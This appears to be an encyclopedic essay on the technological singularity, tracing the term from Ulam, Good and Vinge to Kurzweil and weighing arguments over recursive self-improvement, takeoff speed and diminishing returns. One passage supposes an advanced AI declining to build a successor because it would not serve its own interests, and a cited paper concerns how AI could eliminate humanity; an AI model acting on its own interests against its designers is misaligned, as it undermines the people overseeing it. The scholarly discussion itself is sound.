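# The technological singularity and machine action in the physical world

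## What is the singularity, and where did the idea come from?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in the future after which technological change, driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict. Most versions of the idea rest on a feedback loop. People build an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is good at AI research, that system helps to build a better one, and the process repeats. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, and the rapid, accelerating growth in ability that it might produce is called an intelligence explosion. Such growth could happen inside computers without transforming factories, medicine or daily life, but writers on the subject have often assumed, without argument, that one would lead to the other.

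### The history of the word

The word "singularity" had been applied to technological progress by 1958. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir written for the American Mathematical Society, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, a mathematician and one of the founders of computing, who had died in February 1957. They had discussed the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brings to the way people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

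That sentence is the only record of the conversation. Ulam gives no date for it, does not make clear which of the two men chose the word, and mentions neither computers nor intelligence. The sentence ends a paragraph about von Neumann's worry that civilization might come to care less for abstract science. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) had described his first draft as "written in haste" to meet a deadline. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, which suggests disorder more than growth. The two mathematicians may have intended that meaning, but nobody can now tell.

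The British statistician I. J. Good brought machine intelligence into the idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Good thus proposed a cause, whereas Ulam's sentence describes only a trend. He also saw that machines designing machines would make prediction difficult. In the paper's abstract, he supposes that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines and asks, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

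Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge said in a 2001 interview that the phrase "technological singularity" first came up on a scientific panel in 1982. It appeared in print in January 1983, in a short opinion piece he wrote for the magazine *Omni*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the passage in its entry for *Singularity* and lists no earlier example. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a point as hard to see through as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was partly complaining as a novelist that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress, or its world would make no sense to readers.

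Ten years later, Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for a symposium sponsored by NASA, and most of the later literature cites this essay. It named four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so together with its users, a very close link between a person and a machine, and biological improvement of the human brain. Two of the four start from human beings, so Vinge's singularity was wider than AI. Vinge argued for a break by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection works, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials even faster would leave people about as far behind as people have left animals.

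Vinge knew Ulam's sentence and quoted it, but thought that von Neumann had still been thinking of "normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. According to the 2001 interview, both men expected technology to reach a state that people could not foresee, but Vinge expected this because people would no longer be doing the inventing, while von Neumann, as far as anyone can tell, expected it only because there would be so much invention.

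The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in the book *The Singularity Is Near*, whose first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), is available online from the Kurzweil Library. Kurzweil describes the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". He bases this mainly on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each stage of biological or technical evolution provides the tools for the next, so the pace rises exponentially. He estimates that the rate of fundamental technical innovation doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He also predicts a different outcome from Vinge's, in which people merge with their technology and no distinction remains between human and machine.

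Kurzweil quotes the sentence from the obituary as von Neumann's own words and reads it as a statement about exponential growth. Ulam's text doesn't support either claim. A more serious problem is that an exponential curve has no "knee", Kurzweil's term for the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. The curve rises by the same proportion in every equal interval, and where it appears to bend depends on the scale of the graph. If the vertical axis covers ten times the range, the bend appears a little over three doublings later. Any special moment in the future Kurzweil describes would therefore have to come from something other than exponential growth.

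### Three senses that often run together

By the 2000s the word had many meanings. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine. One of them, the inflexion point at which growth starts to slow down, is nearly the opposite of the popular meaning. Most of the literature, however, falls into three groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, gave the best-known account of them in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He called them schools and said each made a modest core claim and a strong one.

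The accelerating-change school holds that technological progress speeds up further progress, so we should expect more change than in the recent past. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. Kurzweil is the leading advocate.

The core claim of the event-horizon school, which Yudkowsky identifies with Vinge, is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a future in which something smarter produces it will differ in kind. The strong claim is that nobody can predict such a future at all. By analogy, to know where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would move next, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. The school's name comes from astrophysics, where, as *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016)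 explains, the event horizon of a black hole is the boundary past which an outside observer can see nothing and from which nothing returns. Vinge's 1983 image was the centre of the black hole, where quantities such as density become infinite or lose their meaning. The horizon image describes a limit on what can be seen and doesn't require anything to become infinite.

The intelligence-explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky, argues that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of the argument, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and ability rises far above the human level before it reaches any physical limit.

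Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. The forecaster would then be describing a world that the event-horizon school says nobody can describe. The forecaster would also be assuming that chips keep improving at the pace of human engineers, but on the intelligence-explosion view, much faster engineers would have taken over.

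Even among the modest claims, one can be true without another. If human researchers with better and better tools kept speeding technology up, but nobody ever built a mind better than a human one, change would accelerate without an intelligence explosion. Vinge took von Neumann to have had this future in mind. Machines could also overtake people without any acceleration. Sandberg gives a simple model in which human ability stays constant while machine ability rises in a straight line, passes it and keeps rising. People might well experience the crossing as a sudden leap despite the steady rise, because they notice differences in ability near their own level much more than differences far below it.

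An intelligence explosion and a loss of predictability could also occur separately. A single superhuman system could act in ways no one can predict even if it never improved itself. And people might still be able to make broad predictions after an intelligence explosion, such as who will succeed and what physics allows. A spectator who has no idea what Deep Blue will play next can still confidently predict that it will beat an amateur.

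Yudkowsky regards the event horizon as the original meaning because Vinge coined the term. But Vinge's essay is less consistent than this suggests. He treats superhumanity as the essence of the singularity in one place and "the intellectual runaway" as its essence in another, and he presents the blocked view of the future as something science-fiction writers had noticed. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished a loose sense, in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, from a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He took the sense between them, Good's intelligence explosion, as the core one. This seems the most useful choice, because evidence can count for or against a mechanism such as an intelligence explosion, whereas what counts as "unpredictable" depends a good deal on who is predicting and how much detail they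 want.

### What the mathematics says

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no finite value. Kurzweil's example is 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) applies this idea directly, defining the technological singularity as a scenario in which self-accelerating advances "cause infinite progress in finite time".

A quantity can grow to infinity in a finite time if its doubling time shrinks fast enough. Suppose that some measure of technology doubles every 10 years. This is exponential growth, and it never reaches infinity, because every ten doublings take another century. Now suppose that the first doubling takes 10 years, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, each taking half as long as the one before. The doublings end at years 10, 15, 17.5 and so on. Each takes half of the time remaining before year 20, so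 any number of them fits within 20 years. This is hyperbolic growth. If the quantity starts at 1, its size after t years is 20/(20 − t), which is 20 times Kurzweil's 1/x, where x is the number of years left before year 20.

In a middle case, the doublings take 10 years, then 10/2, then 10/3, then 10/4. Each is shorter than the last, but they shrink too slowly for their sum to stay below any fixed limit, so growth keeps speeding up forever without a final date.

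| Growth since the start | Years needed if every doubling takes 10 years | Years needed if doublings take 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 ... | Years needed if doublings take 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4-fold | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 8-fold | 30 | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| 16-fold | 40 | 20.8 | 18.75 |
| about 1,000-fold | 100 | 29.3 | 19.98 |
| about 1,000,000-fold | 200 | 36.0 | 19.99998 |

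On the hyperbolic path, growth reaches a thousandfold about a week before year 20 and a millionfold about ten minutes before it. The ten-minute figure is not a credible prediction, but the first few rows show how hard it would be to tell the two accelerating paths apart early on, since their values are identical at year 15.

Suppose a quantity A grows at a rate proportional to A raised to some power p. Growth is exponential if p is 1 and hyperbolic if p is greater than 1. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. In the halving example, p is 2. Hyperbolic growth can still take a long time to reach the infinite point. If p is 1.1, each doubling takes about 93 per cent as long as the one before it, so if the first doubling takes 10 years, the infinite point is roughly 149 years away.

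The economics-style models assume a power of this kind, which means that any growth faster than exponential must reach infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this result depends on the assumption. For instance, if the rate is proportional to A multiplied by its own logarithm, growth outruns every exponential but stays finite at every date. The middle column of the table grows in much this way. Even if progress in AI is faster than exponential, that does not establish that a singularity in the strict sense lies ahead.

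The halving times come from an argument that Chalmers takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff and a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky. Suppose that chip designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one calendar year and the third takes six months. Because the times keep halving, the total approaches four years however many doublings there are. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since minds can become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse.

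Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects growth to become infinite, and Sandberg found few or none who do. Finite energy and the known laws of physics rule it out, as Chalmers accepts. But a hyperbola that fits a thousandfold rise before failing still describes that rise correctly, just as an exponential describes the early growth of bacteria in a dish that will eventually limit them. Critics who have sometimes dismissed the whole subject because infinite growth is impossible have therefore been too quick.

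Human population growth is the one good historical example, and both sides can cite it. Ord recounts how the economist Michael Kremer, looking back over a million years, found that the percentage growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional to the size of the population. When the population doubled, the percentage by which it grew each year also roughly doubled, which is the hyperbolic case with p equal to 2. The trend lasted a very long time, but Sandberg records that population growth departed from the hyperbola in the 1970s, well short of any infinite point.

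### Takeoff and superintelligence

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts, and their estimates differ enormously. When Vinge wondered what the world would look like shortly after the event, he thought in terms of "a month or two (or a day or two)". Chalmers allowed decades for the step from human-level AI to AI more intelligent than any human, and decades more for the step to superintelligence. He was being deliberately cautious, and thought that years would not be unreasonable.

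Sandberg separates the speed of a takeoff from its breadth. A takeoff could be local, with one system or a small group pulling away from everyone else, or global, with the whole economy rising together. The two are related, because a three-month lead matters little when progress is slow but can mean having a quite different kind of machine when progress is fast enough. Ord lists this effect among the dangers of recursive self-improvement because it favours a winner-takes-all contest.

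Superintelligence means an AI system much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. Chalmers sets a higher bar, requiring a system to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He uses a separate label, AI+, for systems merely more intelligent than any human, so the step from AI+ to superintelligence needs its own argument. Vinge similarly distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a better kind. He thought that a dog's mind, run at great speed for a thousand years of "doggy living", would not arrive at any human insight. If he is right, speed alone will not provide all the abilities people expect of a superintelligence.

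### Inside the computer and outside it

None of these definitions refers to the physical world. Good's machine excels at intellectual activities, and superintelligence is a standard for cognitive tasks. Ord points out that several recent models measure how much AI labour a given stock of computer chips can supply, rather than intelligence, so strictly speaking they describe a "labour explosion". Kurzweil's singularity, by contrast, is a transformation of human life, including how long people live and what their bodies are made of.

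Kurzweil imagines 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and thinking 1,000 times faster. One calendar year would be like a millennium to them, which implies that they would make at least a millennium's progress in that year. But if one of them had to wait a week for a cell culture to grow, the wait would feel like 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. A very clever scientist would use the time well and choose better experiments, and might run thousands of them in parallel or replace some with calculation, but the cells would still take a week to grow. *Can Intelligence Explode?* raises the question of whether anyone inside an intelligence explosion would notice it if everything sped up uniformly. The speedup would be uneven, because a program can be copied in seconds while concrete would still set and patients would still heal at their old rates.

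A change confined to computers could still be enormous, since it might bring many new proofs, programs and designs, and much of modern life already runs on software. But a factory still has to be built after it is designed. For this reason, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats an intelligence explosion, a technology explosion and an industrial explosion separately. In an industrial explosion, the growth of physical production accelerates once automated factories and robots can build more of themselves. This requires ore, energy and machines as well as ideas.

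An AI system's thinking can change the physical world if the system has effective physical agency, which is the ability to reliably bring about intended physical results through people, existing equipment or robots. The heat that a data centre gives off does not count, because it is not an intended result. A robot that drops every third cup has little of this ability, even if it looks human, because it is unreliable. The system does not need a body. If it emails a laboratory an order for an experiment and the laboratory runs it as intended, the system has acted on the physical world through the people who carried out the order.

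A more intelligent system does not necessarily have more effective physical agency. A fairly simple program that controls a chemical plant's valves has a good deal of it within that narrow task. A superintelligence would have none if it had no connection to any machine and nobody was willing to act on its advice.

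## Why expect machine intelligence to improve itself quickly?

Good was arguing for an intelligence explosion at least six years before his 1965 paper made the idea known. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture for IBM, he said that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would "clearly" occur. In the 1965 paper, he said it would "unquestionably" occur, reasoning that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.

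### Good's argument, step by step

Good defines his machine as one that beats everyone at everything, which includes designing machines, but the definition gives no reason to think that such a machine will exist. The self-improvement loop may not need one, since a system that was excellent at AI research and mediocre at everything else could start it. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tested this possibility on a small scale by giving 11 AI agents six AI-engineering tasks. One agent, Claude Opus 5.5, matched or beat the human-built reference systems on all six, while the other ten did much worse on average.

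Good compares his machine with "any man however clever", but thousands of people design a modern AI system, using tools and findings from many thousands more. A machine slightly better than the best individual researcher might still be worse at designing AI than the laboratory that built it, unless it too could work as a laboratory.

Good's argument also requires that the machine can design something better than itself, but so far he has shown only that it can design better machines than people can. Chalmers fills this gap by arguing that if people designed the first such machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. Since it can design a better machine than that, it can design one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor and to every machine after that.

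This yields an endless series of improvements, but not "unquestionably" an explosion, because the argument so far does not establish how large each improvement is. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, made this point in a 2016 paper, *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. If the first redesign adds half of the system's original intelligence, the next adds a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, the system improves forever but never reaches twice its original intelligence.

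Walsh also distinguished being good at a task from being good at getting better at it. A chess champion, for example, may be a poor chess teacher. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this distinction to define recursive self-improvement, which must increase a system's capacity to improve and not just its performance on tasks. A model that writes better essays than its predecessor has not shown recursive self-improvement by this definition, but a model that finds better ways to train models may have.

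*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a self-improvement loop spread across AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computers, in which the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The loop need not run inside a single program that rewrites its own code, as it often does in fiction. Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" more broadly still, to include cases in which people do almost all the work and cases in which the gains soon fizzle out. A laboratory can therefore truthfully report recursive self-improvement while still far from an intelligence explosion.

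### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers rebuilt Good's paragraph as an argument with three premises. The first is that there will be human-level AI. The second is that if there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than any human. The third is that if there is AI+, there will soon be superintelligence. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

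Chalmers offers two arguments for the premise about human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so with enough knowledge people should be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a weakness in the evolutionary argument. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, any creatures wondering about it will find that it evolved in their own case. Chalmers accepted that such doubts should make the argument secondary.

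Whether human-level AI leads to AI+ depends on how people build it. Chalmers calls a method extendible if it is easy to improve and the improvements produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction, he notes, isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation isn't obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point, copying a brain more exactly does not make the copy more intelligent. Machine learning is extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Machine learning produced today's leading systems, so the premise that human-level AI will lead to AI+ looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

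Most of the difficulty lies in the last premise. Chalmers supposes that the first AI+ system exceeds its creator's intelligence by some amount, and that every later system can build a successor that exceeds it by at least as much. Enough of these increases would reach any given level of intelligence. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking increases can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule out shrinking increases. He is correct, but this leaves open whether each system could build such a successor.

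Chalmers expects rapid improvement because of what he calls the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence bring proportional increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations. In his example of diminishing returns, the first gain is also 10 per cent, so the two cases look the same after one generation. But each later gain is half the one before, and even compounded forever, the gains come to only about 21 per cent.

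The thesis only has to hold for one kind of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. But Chalmers has little evidence even for this. He points to Alan Turing, who he suggests was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) makes two objections to this example, and both seem right. First, the example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries had not yet been made, so it cannot show that high returns would last through many rounds of improvement. Second, it treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, though many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Chalmers himself had named the proportionality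 thesis as the most promising target for objections, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his article concentrated on it.

Others have objected that "intelligence" is not one measurable thing. Chalmers's argument doesn't require it to be. It requires only an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, where better programmers can build better programmers, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. Thorstad, who rejects the conclusion, thinks this answer works. In Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, a podcast interview recorded in October 2025, he said that one could replace intelligence with a bundle of a hundred different tests and run the same argument. But the argument still depends on the link between abilities. Programming might improve explosively while political judgement, say, hardly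 improved, and experiments are needed to find out how closely such abilities go together in machines.

Chalmers sorts the ways the argument could fail into three groups. First, there may be no self-amplifying ability, because intelligence is near its upper limit, because people cannot build anything better than themselves, or because returns diminish. Second, the ability may exist but be only weakly linked to anything we care about. Third, it may exist but go unused because of defeaters: disasters, shortages of energy or money, a lack of desire to build better systems, or deliberate prevention. An AI+ system might also decline to create a successor, because its designers made it reluctant or because it could see that a successor would not serve its interests.

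He considered failures of motivation the most likely obstacles to an intelligence explosion. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US Military Academy at West Point, they did not expect their government to block one, since a foreign power would then probably produce one first.

### Effort divided by difficulty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a different form in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Where Chalmers counts generations, Bostrom works with a rate:

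rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. The rate of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. This is close to a truism, since progress is bound to be fast when effort is great and the problem is easy. How the two terms change as the system improves matters more.

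Suppose the system does its own research, so that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence. If difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows linearly. Growth becomes hyperbolic if difficulty falls, so that a system twice as intelligent finds the next unit of improvement half as hard.

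Bostrom's worked example assumes that improving the system gets less difficult over time. Human effort stays constant and would, by itself, double the system's ability every 18 months. The example starts when the system contributes as much to its own improvement as all the people working on it. The first doubling then takes 7.5 months, the next about 4.7 and the third about 2.7. Ability passes a thousand times its starting level just before the end of month 18, when the formula reaches infinity.

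Bostrom argues from history that the difficulty of improving machine intelligence should fall, citing Moore's law combined with advances in software. If capacity doubled every 18 months while research effort stayed roughly constant, each doubling added more capacity than the last for about the same effort. Thorstad shows that this misreads the history. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Research effort also grew, because research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014 and the industry kept up the pace only by adding more people and money.

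Bostrom gives other reasons to expect the difficulty of improvement to be low at the crucial stage. Engineers could simplify the first simulated brain so that it ran faster, give a system far more to read, or run it on more hardware. Present systems might also be a single software insight away from superintelligence. Thorstad accepts that the first improvements to a new technology often come quickly, but he sees no reason here to expect that pace to last long, and he thinks the suggestion of a missing insight only restates the hope it is supposed to support. His criticism undermines the values Bostrom prefers for the equation, but not the equation itself.

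### More copies or better minds

A laboratory could get much of the effect of an intelligence explosion by copying a system it already had, without building a more intelligent one. Training a human researcher takes decades, while copying a program takes minutes if there are chips to run it on. A system about as good as one capable researcher could therefore become a staff of thousands overnight, which answers the worry about comparing Good's machine with a single person.

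More efficient software has the same effect. According to Ord, several recent models treat the amount of AI labour as the available compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers, and these researchers find a way to run each one on half the compute. The same chips can then run 2,000 researchers of the same ability, who can all look for further savings.

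*Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, defends the singularity hypothesis. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic argued that each human researcher brings different ideas and training, whereas a second copy of an AI system brings nothing new. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. He argued that the copies could study different subjects and develop their own ideas, while a company that kept hiring human engineers would have to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The critic granted that a couple of extra Avas would each be worth about as much as the original, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to share all her blind spots. Both views are plausible, and they concern different numbers of copies. Ten Avas would probably do nearly ten times the work of one, but a million might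 do far less than a million times as much, especially if they all had the same wrong idea about what to try next.

Faster chips or more efficient software can speed up a system without adding copies or making it cleverer. If Vinge was right about the dog, however, speed cannot take a mind beyond the kinds of thought it can already have. Shared learning doesn't require a cleverer system either. People pass on skills slowly, by teaching, but once one copy of a program has learned something, engineers can duplicate the program with that learning included. Thorstad concedes that this would help with one known cause of slowing research, the growing amount of knowledge that each new human researcher has to master.

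Removing human delays may require better AI systems, because a system can take over a step from a person only if it performs that step reliably, though it need not perform it better than a person would. These delays matter more as everything else speeds up. Suppose AI systems spend 90 days of a 100-day research cycle on design and analysis, and people spend the other 10 days reviewing the results. If the systems become 100 times as fast and the people do not, the cycle shrinks to 10.9 days, and human review takes up more than nine-tenths of it. Making the systems even faster could then shorten the cycle by at most 0.9 days.

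Thorstad uses the same arithmetic as an objection to fast self-improvement in general. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and one-tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process will never be more than ten times as fast. Ord reaches a related conclusion about the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, which he calls the generation time. If this time is fixed, growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however quickly the improvements grow. Computer time for training and experiments also sets a minimum length for each cycle, even when no human is involved.

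A cleverer system is needed when the next improvement depends on an idea that none of the copies would have, however fast they ran. Nobody knows how often that happens in AI research. Much of the work consists of trying many plausible changes and keeping those that help, which suits a large staff of ordinary ability. If enough of the research is like that, the copies could design a cleverer system, which the laboratory could then copy.

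### One machine or a whole economy

If an explosion did occur, it might happen inside one project or across the world. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later collected in a book. They agreed that machine intelligence could bring much faster growth but disagreed about whether the growth could be confined to a single system.

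Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools were so good at making better tools that it expected to outgrow the rest of the economy. He asked what would persuade an investor to believe it. He compared UberTool to the real work of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in the 1960s set out to build computer tools that would make his own team better at building tools. The team did important work, but it didn't get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought most progress comes from very many small improvements in many places, which spread as people sell them, copy them or change jobs. Farming and industry each made the economy grow many times faster than before, and neither left one small group in charge of the world. He expected machine intelligence to follow the same pattern, with many systems improving together by trading with one another.

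Yudkowsky thought that Hanson's examples left out the important case. Engelbart's tools helped people think but did not change their brains, whereas an AI system that redesigned itself would change the source of all its other abilities. He compared this to human evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same plan, yet only humans build cities. A fairly small set of changes must have made an enormous difference. If a few insights into the design of minds could do the same for a machine, one project might find them first and improve so quickly that it had little need to trade with anybody.

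AI development since 2008 partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. The strongest systems come from large organizations that depend on chips, text and research from around the world, as Hanson would have predicted. But he expected ability to come mainly from vast stores of separately gathered knowledge. Instead, one general learning method can produce ability in many fields at once, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view.

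Hanson later told Chalmers that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would lead to superintelligence eventually anyway. Chalmers answered that Hanson had ignored how long this would take. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade. At that rate they would gain 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people more intelligent than anyone alive today, but the gap between them and us would be far smaller than the gap between a human and a mouse.

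In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the disagreement about speed easier to test by defining slow and fast takeoffs in terms of world output. In a slow takeoff, output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. Even a slow takeoff would require growth averaging about 19 per cent a year for four years, whereas at recent rates world output takes more than 20 years to double.

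Christiano expected a slow takeoff because of competition. He argued that before anyone builds an AI system that can transform the economy in a year, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one, and many people will have been trying to make money from it. That stage could be skipped only if some crucial ability appeared all at once. Yudkowsky's chimpanzee example looks like such a case. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they are less likely to leave a large gain until the end.

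This definition measures the wider economy, but an intelligence explosion could happen before the economy had time to react. If a laboratory kept its best systems for its own research, they might become far more capable within a year while world output grew at its usual rate. Christiano's test is also inconclusive if output never doubles within a year, even if machines have far surpassed people at every kind of thinking.

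### Do ideas get harder to find faster than researchers multiply?

Thorstad argues that the singularity hypothesis needs very good evidence because it requires the growth of machine intelligence to keep accelerating over several orders of magnitude. Nearly every process that accelerates for a while later slows down. A famous model published in 1960, for example, predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad gives four reasons to expect a slowdown: good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, physical resources run short, and large increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in performance.

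Thorstad compares the search for ideas to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish near the surface are caught first and those that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, for example, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Thorstad emphasizes that the remaining ideas are harder to find, and that cleverer researchers will not change this. One response is that more researchers can still find more ideas. Moore's law continued for decades, although each step took more work than the last, because research effort grew along with the difficulty.

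In the past, research effort grew because companies hired more people. In a self-improving system, progress itself supplies the additional researchers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues make this the central idea of *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), and find that automating research can offset the diminishing returns to ideas. Growth could therefore be explosive even if ideas get harder to find. The outcome depends on whether each improvement adds more research effort than the next one requires, and nobody can settle that without measurements.

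Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. But strength at chess and Go is measured on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A player who gains 400 points every few years multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten each time, so linear growth in Elo points is exponential growth in those odds. Chalmers also recognized that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. We therefore can't use Elo points to settle whether machine intelligence would improve itself quickly, and it would be more useful to know whether a given gain makes the next one arrive sooner.

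Kirk-Giannini and Davidson answer Thorstad partly by separating a strong singularity hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for safety. In the Into AI Safety interview, Thorstad called the weak version a retreat. As he understands it, its supporters no longer predict accelerating growth, or machines many times more intelligent than the best human, so theirs is an entirely different claim that needs its own discussion. He has a point about the history, since Good did predict an explosion. Still, a claim doesn't become less likely because its supporters used to make a bolder one, and governments and companies want to know what will happen, whatever it is called. Thorstad also granted that other researchers have built models that support the opposite conclusion.

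### Can a mind improve without better surroundings?

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, raised a different objection in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence belongs to a whole system of brain, body, environment and culture, rather than being a quantity in the brain that an engineer could increase. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably do badly, because it evolved to control a human body. People with extraordinarily high IQ scores seldom make extraordinary discoveries. Most of what lets a modern person solve hard problems lies outside the brain, in language, books, computers and other people. On this view, it takes a civilization to design AI systems, and a somewhat better brain working in isolation could not do the same. Chollet added that scientists already improve their own tools, yet in his judgement science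 advances at a roughly steady pace, because new difficulties absorb the extra effort.

Several of Chalmers's commentators had made similar points about bodies and culture. Chalmers replied that if these things are essential to intelligence, AI developers can build them in. An AI system could have a robot body and live among other intelligent systems, and his argument does not require it to work alone. This reply has become stronger with time, because current systems learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they start with much of the culture that Chollet had in mind, and thousands of copies can divide up a problem much as a research community does. Yudkowsky, in his own reply, returned to the example of chimpanzees, which have had the same planet as humans and have never built a civilization.

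But building them in may be harder than it sounds. A mind learns something from its environment only by being corrected, and some corrections are slow or expensive to get. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) develops this into an objection to self-improvement. A system can generate any number of changes to itself, but it also needs an independent way to tell which of them are improvements. A program that learns chess by playing against itself has one, because the rules determine who won. A program that searches for proofs can use a proof checker. When a system has to judge its own research, its judgment may need improving too, and it may just get better at meeting a mistaken standard.

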